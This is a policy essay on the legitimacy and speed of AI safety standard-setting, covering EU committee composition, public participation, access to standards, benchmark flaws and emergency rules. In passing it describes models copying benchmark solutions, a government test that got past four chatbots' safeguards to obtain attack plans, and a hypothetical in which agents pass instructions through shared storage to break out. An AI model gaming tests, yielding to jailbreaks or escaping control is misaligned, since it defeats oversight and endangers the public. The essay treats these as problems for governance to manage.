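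The European Commission found that the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an expert who worked on both the international and the European committee said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The expert said nobody on the international committee challenged the definition until the Europeans had to apply it to a law.

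Specialists should still write the tests. But they should list, in plain language, every choice that changes who passes or who is protected, so that people outside the field can object before the tests take effect.

### Who sits on Europe's AI committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

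| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The count is incomplete and may cover less than half of the committee. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports more than 300 experts on it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in the sample, but employees of large companies may be more likely to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

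According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in the committee's own questionnaire, launched in March 2025. This seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's count, but both results could describe the same committee if consultants counted as independents. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 89 people, or 62%, were not company employees. The public can't check how consultants were classified in the questionnaire because its results are on a platform that requires a login.

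Seats also matter less than votes, which belong to the national delegations. Two of the 89 members of the British committee that prepares the national position came from civil society, as did about 4% of the members of the French one. A multinational can join several national committees through its local offices. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to have the same line manager.

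Academic researchers who interviewed JTC 21 experts found a similar difference in resources. Large companies tend to send teams, while academics and civil society experts are often frustrated with the process. An expert from one nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. In its own evaluation of the system, the Commission blames the length of the work, its cost, how standards bodies are governed, and a lack of skills.

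### What Regulation 1025/2012 pays for

EU law is meant to correct this imbalance. Regulation 1025/2012 requires the European standards bodies to encourage small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups to take part, and the EU funds one organisation for each. The European Commission reports the average yearly grants, which cover work on every kind of standard, from toys to AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
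|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the group drafting the risk and quality management standards |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a group on inclusiveness |

ETUC's grant for all its standards work would pay for roughly one senior AI engineer.

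The Commission consults the four organisations before it requests a standard. They can join the technical discussions, propose text and lead working groups, but they can't vote on the finished draft. A group that wants to influence a vote has to work through a national delegation, as the French nonprofit SaferAI does. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) lists SaferAI's representatives among those who attended the November 2025 plenary that way.

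The four organisations have changed how the committee works. ETUC and Small Business Standards started the inclusiveness group in 2023, and it produced the newsletter and the questionnaire. The organisations' effect on the standards is harder to establish. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had strengthened protections for fundamental rights, but CEN and CENELEC share working documents only within the committee, so outsiders can't trace a clause to the person who proposed it.

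The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has asked whether the EU should avoid relying on European standards altogether when rights are at stake. Legislators would then have to write far more technical detail themselves. It would be easier for them to set the acceptable level of risk in the law and let the standards committee work out how to measure it.

### How much surveys can settle

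In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey cited in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced AI models. The previous edition (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in the state and also found majority support for required testing. Respondents to that edition also wanted industry, government, universities and civil society to develop the safeguards together.

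National polls had similar results. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 American adults, people generally wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for managing AI. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one.

None of this amounts to agreement on a standard. Two people who both want compulsory tests may disagree about whether the fraud limit should apply to the average user or to each age group. Most respondents have never had to weigh a stricter test against a later release, and their answers might change if a pollster told them the drawbacks of each option.

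### Five ways to take part

The costs in this table are rough estimates, except for the EU grants.

| Route | Who takes part | What they decide | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Anyone with time to read a draft | Nothing directly; the drafters choose what to change | Low for the organiser, but days of unpaid work for a careful commenter | Fake or mass-produced comments |
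| Funded expert advocates | Specialists who represent consumers, workers or others | Wording, through argument; often no vote | €366,000 to €1.65 million a year for each EU organisation | Companies outnumber them |
| Board seats | A few appointed people | A share of every vote | Perhaps $500,000 a year for each seat, with staff | The others outvote them, or they lose touch with the public |
| Citizens' assembly | About 100 to 150 people chosen by lottery | Recommendations on questions of value | $1 million to several million | Politicians ignore the result |
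| Survey | 1,000 to 2,000 people | Nothing; it measures opinion | $50,000 to $200,000 | Answers depend on the wording |

Fake submissions have overwhelmed public comment before. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student on the other side of the debate had generated 7.7 million. AI makes fake comments cheaper to produce. Weinberg (2026) warns in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* that the case for using AI to summarise public views fails if those views are fabricated.

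A citizens' assembly is much harder to flood, because the organisers choose the members. Its weakness is that the government can drop or weaken its proposals. France drew 150 people by lottery to work on climate policy for nine months in 2019 and 2020, at a cost of more than €5 million. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The members later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

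For frontier AI, an assembly could advise the legislature on acceptance levels, and funded advocates could then check that the test methods are consistent with them. Comments would still help catch mistakes, and one well-argued comment can do that as well as many identical ones.

### When Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans

In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. The group broadly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region.

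Participants used Polis, an online tool for submitting statements and voting on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, kept the statements with broad support, and rewrote them as a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A small model trained on the public constitution did about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

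The project had little effect on the final rules. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and was free to ignore the rest. The participants voted without hearing from experts or talking to one another, so the project was closer to an interactive survey than to an assembly.

In a more ambitious effort, California invited every resident to comment online on AI's effects on work and the economy (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). A smaller group, chosen to reflect the state's workforce, would then discuss policy in live forums. Such a group would include few people over 70, which would have mattered in the fraud test.

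Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The announcement does not give the number of participants. According to *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026), the governor had ordered agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable". That wording gives agencies wide discretion not to act on the findings.

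People who volunteer may differ from those who don't. The program's director told Government Technology that the program's insights depend on how well the state publicises it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a project on the state's future rather than AI, avoided much of this problem by recruiting a representative sample of more than 700 people. It also had two control groups, one of which saw the video briefing, so researchers could compare people who only received information with those who also discussed it.

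### The right to read a standard

People can't easily object to a standard if they have to buy it to read it. CEN and CENELEC finance part of their work by selling standards, including those that carry legal weight.

Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the commercial interests. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect a standard.

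The European Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes a reference to it. When the Commission explained this to the European Ombudsman, the Official Journal had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. The Commission also says it must refuse access to drafts and minutes to protect CEN and CENELEC's business.

This reading gives people a right to the text only after the committee has made the most important decisions. Anyone can comment earlier, through a public enquiry, but only after the committee has finished its main draft. The EU could require free publication of every AI draft that goes to enquiry and pay CEN and CENELEC for the lost sales. The committee could still write its early drafts in private.

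### Publishing findings without the dangerous details

Reviewers also have to decide what the public may read about a model. GAO, the investigative office of Congress, faced this problem after it covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its investigators bypassed all four models' safeguards and within 12 hours obtained information for bomb or power-grid attacks. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

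GAO published these conclusions and its answers to the companies' objections, but withheld the prompts, the instructions and the name of the model behind each plan. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the four products. Withholding the names was therefore reasonable, because readers would have treated the results as a ranking.

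A review of a single developer needs to name it. Its findings could fall into three groups:

- **Public at once:** the model and version, the reviewer's time and access, the test's purpose and pass mark, the result, and the developer's reply.
- **Public after a fixed delay:** security flaws that the developer can repair. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, normally allows 90 days.
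- **Confidential:** working attack prompts, dangerous instructions and trade secrets, which the regulator and a second review team could still see.

California's AB 1405 already requires auditors to record some of the information that the public and civil society could use. An audit report must cover the audit's scope, its results and the repairs needed, and the auditor must keep the report for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

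The developer should be able to request a redaction, but an official at the supervising body should decide, because a company could otherwise hide an embarrassing result by claiming it is dangerous to publish. The published version should give the number of passages removed and the reasons.

### What makes participation count

The public needs to take part before the main choices are final. The report on California residents' priorities came out in October 2026, the month after Newsom signed the state's two laws on AI reviewers. But in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI notes that the state's November recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the reviewers. An assembly that began work in January 2027 could still advise on that.

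Participants also need to be paid, or only people with spare time and money will come. Paying 100 people $250 a day for eight days would cost $200,000. With travel, childcare, moderators and experts, the total might be $1.2 million, or 2% of the $60 million budget imagined earlier for an American audit board.

Participants should choose some of the specialists who give them technical support, and at least one of those specialists should have no financial ties to a developer. Participants should also be able to ask for new calculations. In the fraud example, one request to split the results by age would have exposed the problem.

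The board should then answer every recommendation in writing, for example within 60 days, and say which clause it changed or why it refused. Public follow-up would make it harder for the board to quietly ignore recommendations. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 2103, a bill on Engaged California, describes reports that would cover each exercise's participants and recommendations, and what happened to the previous year's recommendations.

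Finally, participants need a way to appeal if the answer they get is poor. Under Regulation 1025/2012, only EU governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard after the Official Journal has cited it, so a trade union or consumer group has to persuade one of them to act. An AI board could let an assembly or a funded advocate appeal to an independent panel when the board gives no reasons, or when a supposedly technical choice changes who bears the risk. The panel could send the clause back for a new decision within 30 days. An urgent test should stay in force in the meantime, because otherwise a developer could use a friendly group's appeal to delay it.

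## How can standards keep pace with AI and stay legitimate?

A 30-day appeal delays a standard only slightly, but drafting can take years, and by the end the standard may describe models that nobody uses any more. Some rules are worth that wait because many people should have a say in them, while others will be useless if they arrive late.

### How much changes while a committee drafts

The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. AISI's own cybersecurity tasks had given 4.7 months, before two newer models beat that trend. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the figure at roughly four months, down from an earlier doubling time of seven months.

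To find the growth during a drafting process, divide its length by the doubling time and raise 2 to that power.

| Drafting time | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length | Growth at the earlier seven-month pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months, typical for ISO/IEC | 9 | 512 times | about 35 times |
| 10 months, close to the EU's Code of Practice | 2.5 | about 5.7 times | about 2.7 times |
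| 3 months | 0.75 | about 1.7 times | about 1.3 times |

The longest task in AISI's cybersecurity suite would take an expert 12 hours. If tasks had to lengthen at the same rate, doubling about every four months, the longest would need to take about 20 hours after three months and 68 hours after ten. After 36 months, about as long as it takes to write the standard, it would need to take more than 6,000 hours, and timing a human expert on it would require three years of full-time work.

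These figures illustrate how much the models being tested can change, but they are not forecasts. AISI says the same of its own curve, and Anthropic accepts that the trend could flatten, though it considers this unlikely. A model that handles tasks 512 times longer isn't 512 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

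An error in the doubling time also matters more when the process is long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% error would put the 36-month figure anywhere from about 290 to 1,024 times, while the three-month figure would stay between 1.6 and 1.8 times.

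Measurements are least reliable for the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in the summer that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

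The benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October agents completed only 35% of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. So real work may lag behind the benchmarks and still change a great deal in three years.

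### The coding test that OpenAI recommended and then dropped

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on it because models had increasingly seen its problems in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

Later in the year OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some reject correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mention, while others accept incomplete solutions. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% from the sound ones, so at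 least ten percentage points of the best score came from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

If lawmakers had taken OpenAI's advice in March and required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 75% on SWE-Bench Pro, they would have had a faulty test in law within months. But the audit gave them no reason to change how many deaths California counts as a catastrophe. People change their minds about acceptable risk, for example after an accident, but much less often than testers find faults in their tests.

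METR changed its time-horizon method three times in 2026. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. In March, METR (2026) explained a correction that had cut recent models' results by up to 20%. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the enlarged suite, and in November METR added much longer tasks.

Rewriting tests this often takes money and scarce specialists. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity test that uses unpublished software flaws. He told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

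AI can help find flaws in existing tests. OpenAI's agents helped researchers identify 200 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and human engineers found 249. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, a board that wants new tests needs people to design them.

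### Three speeds for three kinds of rule

An audit board like the one imagined earlier could work at three speeds. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Acceptance level | Test method | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The legislature, after a citizens' assembly and public comment | The board, on its specialists' advice | Three board members, one of them a public representative |
| Time to adopt | 12 to 18 months | One to three months | Within 72 hours of a report |
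| Next review | After four years | After six months | After 90 days |
| If nobody acts by then | It stays in force | It stays in force, with a public notice that its review is overdue | It expires |

Six months is a sensible limit on the time between reviews of test methods. AI releases come about six months apart, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, so a yearly review could miss a whole generation of models.

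The last row matters most. People should not lose the protection of an acceptance level because a legislature is too busy to review it. There is less reason to keep an emergency rule, because only three people agreed to it and nobody else had time to object.

### One new risk from discovery to review

Suppose a legislature has decided that a model may access a computer without permission in at most 1 in 10,000 test runs. Reviewers test one agent at a time and have never tested 1,000 copies of the same model together.

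1. **3 April 2028.** A reviewer finds that agents in a large group leave one another instructions in shared storage, and that some use them to break out. It tells the developer and the board within 48 hours.
2. **7 April.** Three board members issue an emergency rule. Developers must turn off shared storage for large groups of agents, and reviewers must start testing groups. The rule takes effect at once and expires on 6 July. The board publishes its reasons but withholds the agents' instructions.
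3. **21 April.** A small developer appeals because its product depends on shared storage. The independent appeal panel exempts models too weak to pass a simple hacking test.
4. **22 May.** The board's specialists publish a draft group test, with results for ten recent models under both the old method and the new one. The public has 30 days to comment, and the supervising agency has the same 30 days to object.
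5. **23 June.** The full board adopts the test. Its members disagree about whether the 1-in-10,000 limit applies to each agent or to the whole group, so they refer that question to the legislature.
6. **5 July.** The four members who did not write the emergency rule renew it until 4 October. They can't renew it again.
7. **20 September.** The legislature hears from members of its last citizens' assembly and decides that the limit applies to the group.
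8. **16 January 2029.** The board holds a public hearing on whether the danger justified the rule, what it cost developers and why the old test missed the problem. An outsider leads the hearing and publishes the findings.

Some protection is in place four days after the discovery, and the new test is in place after 81 days. The weak point is step 7, because no board can make a legislature vote on time. If the legislature failed to vote by 4 October, reviewers would have to report both rates, and the ban on shared storage would end.

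The board members who wrote the emergency rule have no vote on renewing it because they would be judging their own work. The Federation of American Scientists criticises a federal plan for classified AI benchmarks on similar grounds. If one body both sets a standard and verifies compliance, nobody outside it has the expertise to catch its mistakes.

Under California's shutdown proposal, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News. Officials would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. That condition works for an order against one model, but a rule for the whole industry also needs a fixed end date, since officials can nearly always argue that some danger remains.

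### How accountants answer urgent questions

For decades, accounting standard setters have had a fast way to handle new kinds of cases. In 1984 FASB, which writes US accounting rules, set up the Emerging Issues Task Force to answer narrow questions before companies settled on conflicting answers. Its members, who come mainly from audit firms, companies and investors, interpret existing rules for these cases, which takes much less time than writing a new standard.

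The task force worked well after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Companies wanted to know whether they could report losses from the attacks as "extraordinary", separate from their normal results. On 28 September, two days before the quarter ended for most companies, the task force decided that they could not, because nobody could reliably distinguish those losses from losses caused by an economy that was already slowing.

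An earlier answer from the task force, to a question about leasing around 1990, did lasting damage. Under the guidance that followed, a company could keep certain partnerships off its balance sheet if outsiders supplied equity worth at least 3% of each partnership's assets and some other conditions were met. Accountants began to use the 3% figure far beyond leasing.

Enron built many of its partnerships around it. In 1997 one of them, Chewco, bought a stake in an Enron investment fund for $383 million, so it needed about $11.5 million from outsiders. But cash from the Enron side backed $6.6 million of the supposed outside money. When Enron corrected its accounts in 2001 to include Chewco and the fund, its reported debt for 1997 rose by $711 million.

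Enron broke the 3% rule in this case. But the rule was also too weak, because a company could meet it and still carry most of the risk. FASB did not replace it until 2003 and had to revise the replacement within a year. FASB's board must now ratify the task force's decisions.

Governments can abuse urgency too. In October 2008, under pressure from the European Union, the international accounting board amended its standard, rather than just interpreting it, to let banks stop valuing some assets at falling market prices. It skipped public comment and let banks backdate the change to July. Deutsche Bank used the new rule to avoid more than €800 million in write-downs that quarter. The change mainly helped the banks that had asked for relief.

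### When a technical change moves the limit

The 3% figure shows how specialists can set an acceptance level without meaning to, and the same could happen in the example of the 1,000 agents. If each agent independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. To reduce the group's risk to 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to make each agent about 1,000 times less likely to break out. If a specialist wrote "per agent" into the test method, the law would allow a danger that legislators may never have imagined, while "per group" would make the law 1,000 times stricter.

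Comparing old and new results, as in step 4, shows such changes. But if a model that used to pass now fails, that doesn't prove anyone moved the limit, because a better test should sometimes change the verdict. The board could ask whether the two methods would still disagree if testers had unlimited time and data. If they would agree, the change only makes the measurement more accurate, and specialists can decide on it. A group's rate of escape would still differ from a single agent's, so the legislature should choose between those two measures.

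Developers could exploit this by claiming that every stricter test moves the limit. Legislators can prevent many of these disputes by saying exactly what a limit applies to, such as each user, each agent or everyone exposed.

### When temporary rules stay

Expiry dates often fail to end rules. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an end date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. California normally lets emergency regulations last 180 days, with two 90-day extensions. But its emergency workplace rules on Covid-19 lasted more than two years, partly because Governor Newsom issued an order that allowed another extension. Most of the ordinary regulation that replaced them did expire, in 2025.

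A board can make an emergency rule harder to renew by allowing only one renewal, requiring new evidence for it, and forbidding a similar emergency rule for a year unless the danger is new. A legislature could still extend the rule, but its members would have to vote in public.

A strict deadline can also end a rule that people still need. In June 2021 the US workplace safety agency issued an emergency Covid-19 rule for health care, and by law it had six months to finish a permanent one. It missed the deadline and withdrew most of the rule in December, as the Omicron variant was filling hospitals. A developer that disliked an emergency rule would have a reason to delay its replacement. The board should start drafting the permanent rule on the day it issues the emergency one, as in the example, where the replacement test was ready two weeks before the first deadline.
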